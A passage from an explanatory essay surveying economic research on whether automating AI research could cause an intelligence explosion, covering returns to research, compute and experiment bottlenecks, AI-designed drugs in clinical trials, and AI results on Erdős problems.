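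Some diffusion lags can be short, however. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate slow diffusion with the fact that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Use rose sharply when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. Users had needed a better product, which the company could supply in one update, rather than years to adapt.

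### What changed in 2026

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better successor, which then does the same. They conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. By July 2026 Narayanan thought it could be achieved in the laboratory, and he defended the framework only "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs.

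He does not expect self-improvement to be such a break by itself, partly because the term covers different things. An AI that tries thousands of small changes to a model and keeps the ones that help would count as self-improvement, but automated systems have done something similar for years. An AI that replaced the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI would be far more significant. He argues that neither would automatically produce humanlike intelligence, a transformed economy or superintelligence. Curing diseases, for instance, would still require clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients.

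His doubts about AI's creativity have held up less well. He thought AI was nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, and illustrated this with a remark by Dwarkesh Patel. In November, Patel brought his own forecasts forward, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also acknowledged a limit to the diffusion argument. In a May essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of slow economic change but not their views on safety, they agreed that someone who uses AI for an attack does not have to wait for organisations to adapt. Slow diffusion therefore delays the benefits of AI more than some of its dangers.

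### Why the microscope did not end invention

Earlier inventions that helped people invent each improved only part of research, such as observation or communication, and left the rest to people. They often gave people more to do. Once microscopes had revealed bacteria, for example, people could invent ways to kill them.

The idea production function may explain why these tools did not make growth explode either. A better research tool raises the constant q. With β = 3.1 and research effort growing at its average pace since 1930, a tool that doubled q would immediately raise technology growth from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent a year. But ideas would then get harder to find faster than before, so growth would fall to about 1.9 per cent after 16 years and eventually return to 1.4 per cent. Technology would end up about 25 per cent more advanced than without the tool. Baily and colleagues expect a method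 of invention to raise growth for as long as researchers use it, but that is true only if ideas do not get harder to find or the tool keeps improving. Otherwise it raises growth only temporarily, as the light bulb did, though over a longer period.

To be the last invention humans need to make, AI would have to do the parts of research that earlier tools left to people. Generative AI already has a wider reach than any single earlier tool, because Baily and colleagues find uses for it in observation, analysis, communication and organisation. But a tool can help with every stage of research and still need a person to direct it.

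AI would also have to keep improving without people. Thompson argues that earlier technologies never did this. Cars, for example, changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this possibility central to his case for taking AI seriously. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) wrote that people might soon build a system that could develop its own successor, which would transform the economy.

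Weaker forms of self-improvement are old. Engineers have long used machine tools to make better machine tools, and computers to design better computers. But people supplied the ideas for each new version, so the number of engineers limited the pace of improvement. A cycle of improvement that needs no engineers would be new. It would remove the reason people still had to invent after earlier methods of invention appeared, although growth would still depend on how quickly ideas became harder to find.

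### Whether AI could install itself

The comparison with electricity assumes that a new technology is a tool people have to reorganize their work around. But an AI that could do a whole job might fit into existing work the way a new employee does. Firms already know how to bring in a new employee. They provide an email account, some manuals and a manager, and the newcomer learns the rest by asking. Besiroglu made a related point in his debate with Clancy.

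A drop-in replacement would also save much more this time. Power was a small part of a factory's costs, so cheaper power could not help much until owners redesigned the building. Labour's share of national income is far larger, so replacing workers could bring large gains before any reorganisation, which could add more later.

AI could also do much of the reorganising. The ten workers in the J-curve example spent three years on redesign, mostly doing work that AI agents increasingly do, such as writing software, documenting procedures and preparing training. If agents did it in a month, output would barely dip. Established firms might still resist, but new ones could build their work around AI from the start. Baily and colleagues cite evidence that earlier forms of AI spread fastest in firms that had been digital since their founding, because those firms had less to change.

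This reply is strongest for work that consists of digital information and that a firm can change without asking anyone. It is weaker where much of the necessary knowledge is not written down, because an experienced nurse or mechanic may not be able to explain everything a newcomer needs to know. It is also weaker where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan argues that an AI agent can be general-purpose, work without supervision, or handle high-stakes tasks, but for now can combine only two of these. A drop-in replacement for a surgeon or an air traffic controller would need all three.

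Better AI would not remove the need for approval in regulated work. An AI could prepare an application for a new drug overnight, but the regulator would still want results from patients, and legislators would have to decide who is liable when an unsupervised system makes a mistake. Radiology is a popular example of how slowly such work changes. About ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years. The magazine Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models and employed 55 per cent more radiologists. But this is weak evidence about an AI that could do the whole job, since those models do particular tasks and doctors remain responsible for the patient.

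Using AI for physical work presents the same difficulty as electrifying factories did. An AI can plan a new warehouse, but someone or something has to build it, and the owner may prefer to wait until the old one wears out. Robots could eventually do the building, but firms would first have to make and install them.

Fewer of these obstacles apply to AI research. The laboratories that develop AI are also its first users, they can change their own procedures without a regulator's approval, and much of their work is software. Slow adoption is therefore likely to protect human inventors for much longer in medicine or construction than in AI research.

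## Whether returns to research diminish too fast

AI laboratories can use their own inventions almost at once, but new ones may become too hard to find. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and machines would run out of easy discoveries faster than people do. Progress would keep speeding up by itself only if each improvement added enough research effort to find the next, harder one.

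### Three paths for an automated laboratory

Suppose that AI does all the research in a laboratory whose stock of chips never grows. Each time its software becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose also that twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast (λ = 1), and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The returns to research effort, r, then determine how long the later doublings take:

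| r | β | First four doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Progress fades |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Progress stays steady |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Progress accelerates to a singularity after about 41 months |

When r is 0.5, a doubling of efficiency gives the laboratory twice as many researchers, but each adds only a quarter as much to the growth rate, so the growth rate halves and the next doubling takes twice as long. When r is 2, each researcher still adds about 71 per cent as much as before, so twice as many researchers raise the growth rate by about 40 per cent. Growth could not keep accelerating for ever, because r would fall below one as software approached its physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

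A loop too weak to sustain acceleration can still bring a burst of progress. Suppose r is 0.5, and replacing people with machines multiplies research effort by 100 overnight. Efficiency would double almost seven times in the first year instead of once, and by the end of that year growth would have slowed to its original rate.

### Chips, crops and medicines

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best-known evidence that they are. It compares research effort with progress in several fields. Chip makers have doubled the density of transistors about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the mid-2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. The paper also found that raising crop yields and finding new drugs took more and more research.

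But ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above one. Over those four decades or so, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so r was about 5. This matches the β of 0.2 that Davidson and colleagues use for hardware. For the US economy as a whole, r is only about 0.32. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but only in chip research did gains outpace the growth in effort. Whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration therefore depends on whether its returns are closer to those of chip research or those of the whole economy.

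### Estimates for AI software

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort over a period when both grew steadily. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared this method with statistical models that allow for random variation and sudden jumps. They applied the methods to Stockfish, an open-source chess program that needs less and less computing power to play at a given strength, and estimated r for computer chess at 0.83.

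Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, studied three branches of AI research, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They estimated research effort from published papers and compared it with estimates of how quickly software had become more efficient.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
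| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

The range for chess is a 95 per cent interval, and the others are 90 per cent intervals. An earlier analysis, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), put r for AI software between 1 and 4. These figures are far above the economy-wide estimate, so acceleration is a serious possibility. But only the range for language models lies entirely above one, and all the figures depend on doubtful measurements.

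Measuring research effort is the main difficulty. If software becomes three times as efficient each year while effort doubles, r is about 1.6. If effort triples too, r is 1. For chess, researchers could count only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the number of people working on the leading programs usually grows much faster. Language models borrow ideas from computer vision and from universities. University research has probably grown more slowly than research at the laboratories, so including it would raise the estimate of r.

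Other problems bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Laboratories' computing power was growing very quickly in the same years, and some software improvements work well only in very large models, so researchers may be getting credit for gains that came from bigger computers. Ho and Whitfill also calculated that if experiments need computing power that the laboratory cannot add, the effective value of r falls by about two thirds, to below one in all three fields. Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of research effort explained progress significantly better than assuming effort made no difference. The data are probably poor, but this means that the history of these fields does not give a precise value of r.

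Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would imply if they held. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, AI progress would be more than ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

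Although r determines whether progress accelerates, the speed of the projected acceleration depends heavily on λ. The projection's value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers find ideas 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most one because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and nearly four years if λ were 0.5.

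### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough while people still do much of the research. Their test multiplies three elasticities, each of which measures how much one thing changes in response to another:

1. How much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. They set this at one, because algorithmic efficiency, laboratory staff and laboratory computing power have all roughly tripled each year.
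2. How much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the number they know least about.
3. How much the index rises when algorithms become more efficient. A 1 per cent improvement adds about 0.065 points.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than one. The 15 per cent threshold follows from the first and third numbers. If one extra point on the index makes research 15 per cent more productive, algorithms eventually become 15 per cent more efficient, which adds about another point (15 × 0.065) to the index.

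Cunningham and colleagues estimate the second number at 9 per cent by comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. They assume that AI gave engineers no measurable help at that time. By 2026 engineers at Anthropic reported that it made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, an outside improvement worth one point leads to about 0.6 points more, then 0.3, and so on, for a total of about 2.4. The loop more than doubles the effect of other improvements, but it would fade without them.

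The estimate is rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely exaggerated, and writing code is only part of research. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI went from helping little to helping a great deal, so the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones.

The threshold is also uncertain. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about 2.5-fold a year for training the largest models to tenfold for all stages of development combined. If the figure is tenfold and research effort has still only tripled, the first elasticity is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. If it is 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. The conclusion that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration therefore depends on which estimate is right.

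### Acceleration in AI research but not in the economy

The test covers only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, the skills that help to improve AI. It leaves out broad capabilities, which the rest of the economy needs, so AI research could accelerate while these improved slowly.

Mathematics and much of programming could speed up along with AI research, because computers can check the answers in those fields too. In medicine or construction, feedback is slower and more expensive, and AI may need data that better algorithms cannot provide. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if gains in algorithmic efficiency continued to improve them. The slower fields could catch up if narrow systems discovered, for example, an algorithm that learned new skills from very little data.

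Even AI research may speed up only for a while, because machines are better at improving some parts of it than others. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use half the computing power. If AI eliminated the computation in one step, training would become only twice as efficient, and progress would stall unless AI could improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts, and a laboratory could easily mistake one for the start of an intelligence explosion.

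### More researchers or better ones

In the standard model, having ten times as many AI researchers is as good as making each researcher ten times as productive. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects that this absurdly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original language models.

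Tadepalli distinguishes progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks.

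Each type has its own version of r, which must be greater than one. For efficiency, he estimates that the computing power AI needs to do the same tasks falls about 2.5-fold each year, while laboratories' staff grow about 2.4-fold. That gives an r of 1.07, barely above one.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. He uses the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon removes about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do. This gives 3.45, well above the threshold. But some short research tasks, such as choosing which of two ideas to pursue,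 may be hard for reasons unrelated to length.

To allow for the uncertainty, he ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible values for each input. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the runs. In another 37 per cent, only the capability condition held, so slow progress in efficiency prevented an explosion. He warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The rate of efficiency progress matters far more than anything else. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues depends on nearly the same unknown, so if the laboratories measured efficiency better, that would help to settle both.

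### Working in parallel

Diminishing returns are only one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues think could prevent an intelligence explosion, and they judge that this one probably would not. They find the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would, a question that Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer with data from four laboratories in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. Chan and colleagues have only indirect evidence on hard-to-automate tasks, from models like Davidson and colleagues' multi-sector condition, and no direct evidence on work that simply takes time, such as long training runs. They conclude that a coherent path to an explosion fits what is known. But much of the support comes from the estimates of r, and the other frictions could stop an explosion even if those estimates are right.

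In Trammell's model of parallel research, r below one still rules out an explosion, but r above one is not enough to produce one, because laboratories also have to keep getting better at dividing up the work.

AI research is hard to divide for two reasons. Many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once but do not make each one finish sooner. Researchers also need different ideas, and copies of one model share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. He expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because they can alter a model far more easily than a person.

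He also proposes a test in which researchers give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time. That would show at what size the agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools let the groups grow larger before that happens.

### How quickly each generation can build the next

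Most of these models treat improvement as continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next. But a laboratory has to design, train and test a system before that system can work on its successor. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this period the generation time and proves that a singularity is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

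Suppose each generation takes three months. The first doubles AI's capability, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. After two years AI would be about 69 billion times as capable, but its capability would still be finite on every date. If each generation instead took half as long as the one before, as in a speed explosion, infinitely many would fit into six months, and there would be a singularity even if each added the same small amount.

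Generation times seem unlikely to approach zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a leading model can take three months or more, and developing a new method of making chips can take decades. Laboratories can shorten the generation time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, although nobody knows how far that can go. Ord thinks AI progress could plausibly speed up as machines replace people, settle at a much faster but steady rate once the generation time stops falling, and finally level off.

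Ord's analysis also limits what we can conclude from any estimate of r. Economists usually assume that returns follow the same simple formula at every level of technology, so they can measure r now and project it forward. If the formula changes, returns that are high today could become low later, or the reverse. Even a growth rate that rises from 10 per cent a month to 20 and then 30 does not show that a singularity is coming, because growth can keep speeding up for ever without becoming infinite at any date. Ord still counts returns above one as evidence for an explosion, but he wants laboratories to report their generation times too.

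In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said self-improvement probably would not set off an intelligence explosion. He does not find this very reassuring, because AI progress could become dangerously fast without one. If machines did AI research ten times as fast as people, with no further acceleration, laboratories would make a decade of progress every year.

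## Whether compute, experiments and the physical world limit automated research

Estimates of the returns to research usually measure effort by the number of researchers. But researchers also need chips, laboratory equipment, materials, patients and time. If machines supplied almost unlimited thinking and nothing else changed, inventions might arrive much faster or hardly any faster, depending on how far thinking can replace the other inputs.

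### The steps of an invention

The economist Alexander Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides invention into four steps: choosing a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something specific, and testing it. Physical products often need two more, because someone has to build the design and a regulator may have to approve it. For a new drug, the steps look like this:

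| Step | What it involves | Help from AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Deciding which malfunctioning protein to target | Some, from patterns in large data sets |
| Propose a mechanism | Working out how a drug could act on the protein | Some, from combining known ideas |
| Design | Picking one of about 10⁶⁰ possible molecules | A great deal |
| Build | Making the molecule | Depends on robots |
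| Test | Trials in patients, which take more than ten years | Little |
| Approve | A regulator's review | Help with writing the application |

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, explain that design benefited most because AI does best when there are too many possibilities to try one by one, when success is easy to define, and when data are plentiful or a computer can generate them. Their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which does in seconds what used to take years of laboratory work.

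Faster design has made clinical trials, which cost about $2 billion per drug, the bottleneck in drug discovery. AI can lay out a chip's circuits in hours instead of months, but engineers still have to decide what the chip should do, and a factory still has to make and test it.

Oettl multiplies the four steps together:

research productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests

In the more detailed version by Agrawal and colleagues, the design term is the chance that a design passes its test, and the testing term is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time. The terms are multiplied, so doubling any of them doubles productivity, but the chance of passing cannot exceed 100 per cent. If one design in ten passes today, perfect design would raise productivity tenfold, and after that only more or faster tests would help.

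In software, as in mathematics, computers can do the testing too, so an AI can go from a question to a tested program thousands of times without a physical experiment. AI research is also mostly software, but testing a new way of training a model can take an enormous number of chips.

### Researchers and chips

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily AI firms can replace chips with researchers. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Over that decade computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two inputs are easy to exchange, firms should have responded by using many more chips per researcher. The equation is

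ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where K is the computing power used for research, L is the number of staff, w is their pay, p is the price of computing and σ is the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers.

This chip model gives a σ of 2.58, so researchers can replace chips quite easily. But it does not account for larger models needing larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu also estimated an experiment model, in which the second input is the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its leading models. These experiments became more expensive relative to staff, yet firms spent a growing share of their money on them, as expected if staff cannot replace them. The estimated σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

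Suppose that AI gives a firm ten times as much research labour while its stock of chips stays the same. If labour and the other input start with equal weight, the weak-link formula gives these results:

| Model | σ | Research effort after the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | 2.58 | 4.6 times as much |
| Chip model, with computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | 2.9 times as much |
| Experiment model | About 0 | No change |

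In the experiment model, the new researchers have no compute to test their ideas. Better algorithms would let a firm do more with the same chips, but they would not help because the model assumes that leading AI models, and the experiments needed to improve them, grow in the same proportion.

These differences determine whether an intelligence explosion could happen on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above one, an explosion has the usual requirement that the returns to research effort, r, exceed one. If σ is below one, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion requires new ideas to become easier to find as knowledge grows. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion. But with σ at 0.89, unlimited labour could still raise research effort about 325-fold, so progress could speed up for a long time before the ceiling mattered.

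The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each firm used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. The number of large experiments a firm could run is therefore constant in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the experiment model's estimate badly wrong.

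If the chip model were correct, taking the size of the leading models into account should not change its estimate of σ, but doing so lowers σ from 2.58 to about zero. Whitfill and Wu say all their checks gave similar results, but one gave the 0.89 in the table, which is below the crucial value of one. The data also end in 2024, before AI did much research itself. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised experiments, which could measure σ more directly.

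### Bottlenecks within a research project

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the idea of weak links to a single field of research. He was one of Aghion's co-authors on the 2019 chapter, along with Charles Jones. In his model people do some research tasks and machines do others, and "machines" include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money among the tasks so as to make progress as fast as possible. If machines become infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changes, the rate of progress initially rises by a factor of

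(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

where h is the share of the budget that now goes to all the other tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for a one-off jump in output has the same form, because in both cases resources move to the tasks that still limit progress.

Benjamin Jones mostly uses a σ of 0.5, which makes the exponent 2, and assumes that two thirds of research spending goes on people.

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | h | Progress speeds up by a factor of |
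|---|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines do now | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All the tasks machines do now | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| Those and a quarter of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| Those and 90 per cent of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

For progress to become ten times as fast, machines would have to take over about half of human research tasks, however capable the machines were. Even millions of very capable AI systems would not be enough if more than half of the work had to happen outside a computer.

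The 225-fold figure is also too high for most sciences, because it assumes that laboratory buildings, instruments and electricity become infinitely productive along with AI. If half of the spending on these things stayed as necessary as it is now, automating 90 per cent of human tasks would still speed up progress about 18-fold, and automating all of them would speed it up 36-fold. A tenfold gain would require automating about 78 per cent of human tasks instead of half. In this model, AI could speed up research much more in fields where the work is mostly thinking than in fields that spend most of their budget on equipment and experiments.

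The value of σ comes from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They found that σ was below one in each of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields they covered, and typically about 0.5. But they measured how a team's results depend on its members, not how easily machines replace people, so the figure is only a rough guide to AI. The history of particle physics is more direct evidence. Computers made its calculations enormously faster, but people still do a large share of the important work, partly because new tools created new tasks for them.

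The formula gives only the initial gain, which shrinks over time if ideas get harder to find.

### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Drug makers test new drugs in three phases. Phase 1 checks a drug's safety in 20 to 100 people, Phase 2 looks for signs that it works in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which cites the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), about 70 per cent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 per cent of those pass Phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of those that reach Phase 3 pass it. So six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get through all three.

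AI seems to have raised the pass rate in the first phase of clinical trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1, but only about 40 per cent passed Phase 2, close to the usual rate. AI appears to be good at designing molecules that behave well in the body, but whether changing a particular protein helps patients depends on the biology of the disease, which researchers often do not understand. If AI raised the Phase 1 pass rate from 70 to 85 per cent and changed nothing else, about a fifth more drugs would succeed.

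Later evidence supports this. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that a paper in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" and found that AI-derived drugs still face the usual difficulty of proving in Phase 2 that they work. Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade. Santoro (2026) argues that AI transformed the search for molecules, but that this search was never the expensive part of making a medicine or the part most likely to fail.

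By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The two leading candidates are very different:

- **Zasocitinib**, a psoriasis drug from Takeda, beat an approved rival in a Phase 3 trial in June 2026, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. According to IntuitionLabs, a vendor that tracks AI drug discovery, its developers started around 2016 with physics-based computer models and a target that researchers already knew to be important. This makes it a doubtful example of an AI discovery. It has also taken about a decade, much like an ordinary drug.
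- **Rentosertib**, from Insilico Medicine, treats a deadly scarring of the lungs called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. In a small Phase 2 trial, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients on the highest dose, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. The first patient in its Phase 3 trial received a dose on 9 September 2026.

Rentosertib is better evidence that AI can discover medicines, but its Phase 3 trial will follow each patient for 52 weeks, so full results cannot arrive before late 2027. MedCity News reports that an AI-designed antibody for severe asthma is also entering Phase 3, while Isomorphic Labs, a company built on AlphaFold, has postponed its first human trials to the end of 2026. A drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs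 faring in the clinic?*).

Much of the work in a clinical trial is organising people. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, expects AI to help with statistics and with writing regulatory documents, but doubts it will help much with opening hundreds of trial sites, negotiating with each one and recruiting patients. Academic research also faces delays before any experiment begins. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, says that winning a biomedical grant takes 12 to 18 months.

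AI could still improve drug development without shortening any trials. If it could predict perfectly which drugs would pass, each trial programme would be about 15 times as likely to produce a medicine. It would have to predict Phase 2 and Phase 3 failures, which it cannot yet do.

### Laboratories, materials and robots

Some of the testing before clinical trials is easier to automate. In the extreme case Agrawal and colleagues describe, robots do nearly all the laboratory testing and scientists only supervise. They note that better robots may depend on software at least as much as on hardware, in which case progress in AI would speed up physical experiments too.

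A robot saves a larger share of the time when an experiment is mostly handling than when it is mostly waiting. Suppose a technician needs two eight-hour days to prepare an experiment, and the cells then take five days to grow. A robot that worked twice as fast and did not stop at night would finish the preparation in eight hours, which would shorten the experiment from seven days to just over five. If the same preparation were for a two-hour chemical reaction, the robot would shorten the experiment from more than two days to ten hours.

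Robots can also run many experiments at once, which matters most when there are many things to try. Oettl mentions that AI has predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, any of which might be a useful material. One laboratory making and testing ten a day would need about 600 years to finish, but a thousand would need about seven months. The search for materials is therefore limited mainly by the number of machines, which investment can change, unlike the length of a drug trial.

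### Ways around the limits

Simulation has the most evidence behind it, but only in some fields. AlphaFold replaced a great deal of laboratory work, and computer models helped produce zasocitinib, a drug that succeeded in Phase 3. Whole cells are much harder to simulate. *AI in pharma the wrong half is winning*, from the newsletter Diving into Genetics and Genomics, describes a 2025 comparison in which simple linear models matched five large AI models at predicting how cells respond to changes. A good simulation of a cell or a patient would need much better data, which has to come from experiments.

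Extrapolating from small experiments could help AI firms most. If a test at a thousandth of full size gave reliable results, a firm could run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their experiment model but do not measure it. They point out that a fixed advantage would not change whether an intelligence explosion happens, because AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Some improvements to AI software also work well only in very large models, so small tests would miss them. Extrapolation often fails in medicine, where at least 70 per cent of the drugs that look promising in Phase 2 fail in the larger Phase 3 trials.

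The evidence that AI can choose better experiments is mixed. The high pass rate in Phase 1 suggests that AI already screens out some bad molecules, but the ordinary rate in Phase 2 suggests that it cannot yet tell which treatments will work. In another model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, whose abstract The Living Library reproduces, better prediction can increase or decrease the demand for tests, depending on the type of innovation. A firm with a good list of candidates may need fewer tests to find a winner, or may find more candidates worth testing.

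A growing economy could also build more laboratories, robots and chips. In Benjamin Jones's model, the initial rate of progress in a field is proportional to its budget, so an economy that became ten times richer and spent the same share on research would make progress ten times as fast, if prices stayed the same. This argument rests on growth models and requires machines that can do physical work cheaply. The effect also begins only after output has risen, so it could strengthen an acceleration that something else had started, but could not start one.

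More chips would directly relax the limit on AI research. Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion hold the stock of chips fixed, but it has been growing quickly. If their experiment model is right, though, extra chips speed up research only when a firm uses them to run more experiments, not when it trains proportionally larger models.

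## How much inventing AI systems do now

In 2026, AI systems solved several of the hardest problems in mathematics, where testing an idea requires no patients or factories. They also broke a proposed digital signature scheme, found an unfamiliar enzyme system, and did a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Good's machine would go further, because it would also be better than people at deciding what to work on. How close today's systems are to that machine depends on who chose each question, who supplied the idea, and how anyone knew the answer was right.

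### Mathematics and computing

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs, out of n points on a flat surface, can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A grid at a carefully chosen scale gives slightly more, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could give many more. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

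OpenAI (2026) describes the model as general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems, so people's only part in choosing the question was to supply the collection. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

The idea came from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the ordinary whole numbers. The best earlier grid rests on one such system. The model replaced it with more complicated systems, whose extra symmetries produce more pairs at distance one. Number theorists knew these tools well, but nobody had applied them successfully to this problem. The number theorist Arul Shankar thinks the proof shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas", while Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Scientific American that the model "did not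 invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". But many human inventions also use a known tool in an unexpected place. This one was also useful to later research, since four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

Famous successes are a poor guide to how often AI systems succeed. In January 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported trying a model on 700 of Erdős's open problems. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. In May another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353, or about 2.5 per cent, for a few hundred dollars each. Erdős's problems also suit AI unusually well, because most are in the branches of mathematics where language models do best. Progress since then has been quick. In October OpenAI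 released 377 results, most of which took a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

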